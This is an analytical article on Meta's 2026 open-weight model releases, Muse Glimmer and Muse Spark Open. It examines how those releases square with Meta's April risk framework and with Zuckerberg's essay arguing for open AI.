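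Meta compared Muse Glimmer with two open models of similar size, Google's Gemma4-31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, on about two dozen benchmarks. Muse Glimmer did best on half of them, including tests of online research, writing code and reading scientific charts. These benchmarks measure usefulness rather than how much an attacker would gain, and SiliconANGLE reports no risk level for the model.

A defender of marginal risk might argue that a model so similar to two others adds little danger. The benchmarks only partly support this, because two models can write code equally well but differ greatly in how well they troubleshoot an experiment with a virus.

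The April framework may not have required a rating for Muse Glimmer. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text). A model with 30 billion parameters would need more than 500 trillion tokens to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, far more than developers normally use. Below that level, Muse Glimmer would count as frontier AI only if it was likely to match or exceed more advanced models in a dangerous area, and a model of this size probably wouldn't.

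One reason for caution is that Meta trained Muse Glimmer on data generated by its Muse Spark models, which it had rated high in chemistry and biology. A small model can gain some of a larger model's abilities from such training. How much it gains in biology depends on what the generated data contained, so a developer would need to test the small model to find out.

### Zuckerberg's argument for open release

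On the same day, Zuckerberg published an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, which is mainly about power. He argues that a few institutions should not control superintelligence, meaning AI that is more capable than people, and calls the balance of power "the foundation of safety". He writes that it seems "inherently problematic" to treat an extreme concentration of power as the only safe path.

Zuckerberg compares a society in which many people have advanced AI with one in which very few do. This differs from the argument that a release adds little because similar models already exist. A decision about a single model rarely makes as much difference as his comparison implies. If Meta held back one set of weights for six months, people could still use Meta's hosted products and other developers' open models.

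The argument is also more convincing for some dangers than for others. InfoCom's *Ο Zuckerberg προειδοποιεί κατά της συγκέντρωσης ισχύος στην εποχή της AI* (2026) reports Zuckerberg's view that wide access can improve security because more people will find weaknesses and protect their systems. That is plausible for software. For biological and chemical threats, he instead proposes tighter control over the production and distribution of dangerous materials, and faster development of treatments. He seems to accept that giving everyone the same model is not a sufficient defence against those threats.

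Tighter controls would help, but a company that publishes weights before governments introduce them is relying on protection that may not exist yet.

The essay comes closest to a counterfactual argument when it discusses other countries. According to InfoCom, Zuckerberg wants the United States and its allies to lead the world in open-source AI, and asks for fewer restrictions on American developers. This suggests that if American companies hold back, others will supply the open models that people use. That may be true, but an argument about who leads doesn't establish that a particular Meta model would add no risk beyond that of the models already available.

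Zuckerberg also said that Meta was planning independent oversight of its model release decisions. The April framework leaves these decisions to the company's own executives. Independent oversight could fix this weakness, but how well would depend on whether the overseers can see the full test results and stop a release.

### Muse Spark's weights become public

In the August essay, Zuckerberg said that the next open model would come soon. But when Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in early September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights, according to Constantin (2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

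On 15 October Meta published the weights of the previous version, Muse Spark 1.2, as Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by a team at Meta, says the model shares its base model with Muse Spark 1.3, the newest closed version. The two therefore differ mainly in their later training, some of which outsiders could try to reproduce.

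Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states in one sentence that Meta evaluated the model under its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". The announcement doesn't give a level for each area. Meta refers readers to the model card for detailed results and says it will publish a full evaluation report soon.

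The framework in that sentence has a different name from the one Meta published in April. Its thresholds may differ too, so the October release isn't necessarily a result under the April rules.

If the April rules applied, it is unclear how the release complied with them. Meta had rated the first Muse Spark at the high level in chemistry and biology before safeguards. Under the April rules, a version with minor improvements keeps the original's level and needs safeguards at least as strong. The original's safeguards in April included monitoring users for signs of misuse, which Meta can't do with a model that people run themselves.

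Version 1.2 may have been different enough for Meta to assess it again, and Meta may have rated it moderate even without safeguards. PyTorch describes it as optimised for coding, so it could be weaker at biology than its general ability suggests. But a moderate rating would be somewhat surprising, since newer models are usually more capable. Two days earlier, *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) had reported that Meta could not rule out that another new model, Muse Wonder, would reach the high level in chemistry and biology without safeguards.

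Meta may instead have relied on safeguards inside the weights. It gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training to make it harder to misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails", in PyTorch's words. This helps protect against misuse by people who download the model and don't modify it, who are probably the large majority, but it helps much less against the attackers described in the April framework, who retrain the model.

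On the day of the release, the developers of PyTorch's training software TorchTitan added support for fine-tuning Muse Spark Open, and Meta encouraged people to customise the model with it. Companies have good reasons to fine-tune the model, and an attacker could do so without Meta's help. But a refusal rate measured on the original weights is weak evidence of how often modified copies will refuse.

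The most informative result would be the model's performance in biology after Meta had deliberately trained it to be dangerous. If the model stayed well below the high level, the release would be consistent with even a strict reading of the April rules. If it reached that level and Meta published the weights because the unmodified version refused most requests, the new threshold would have failed in the case where it mattered most. Meta's announcement mentions "strong safeguards" but does not describe such a test.

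Meta could have tried to defend the release by pointing to other open models, but it didn't. It calls Muse Spark Open the most capable open-weight model from the United States, which doesn't rule out foreign models that are as good or better. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* describes the release as a response to the progress of Chinese open-weight developers. If one of their models gives attackers the same help, then under a counterfactual test Muse Spark Open would add less risk than its abilities suggest.

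Even then, Meta would have to consider how easy its model is to run. Meta says the model is the first of its class to work on a desktop, using two Mac Studio computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. These are expensive, but a small organisation that could not manage a rack of specialised servers could afford them. If Meta is right that comparable models can't run this way, its release lets a new group of people use a model this capable privately.
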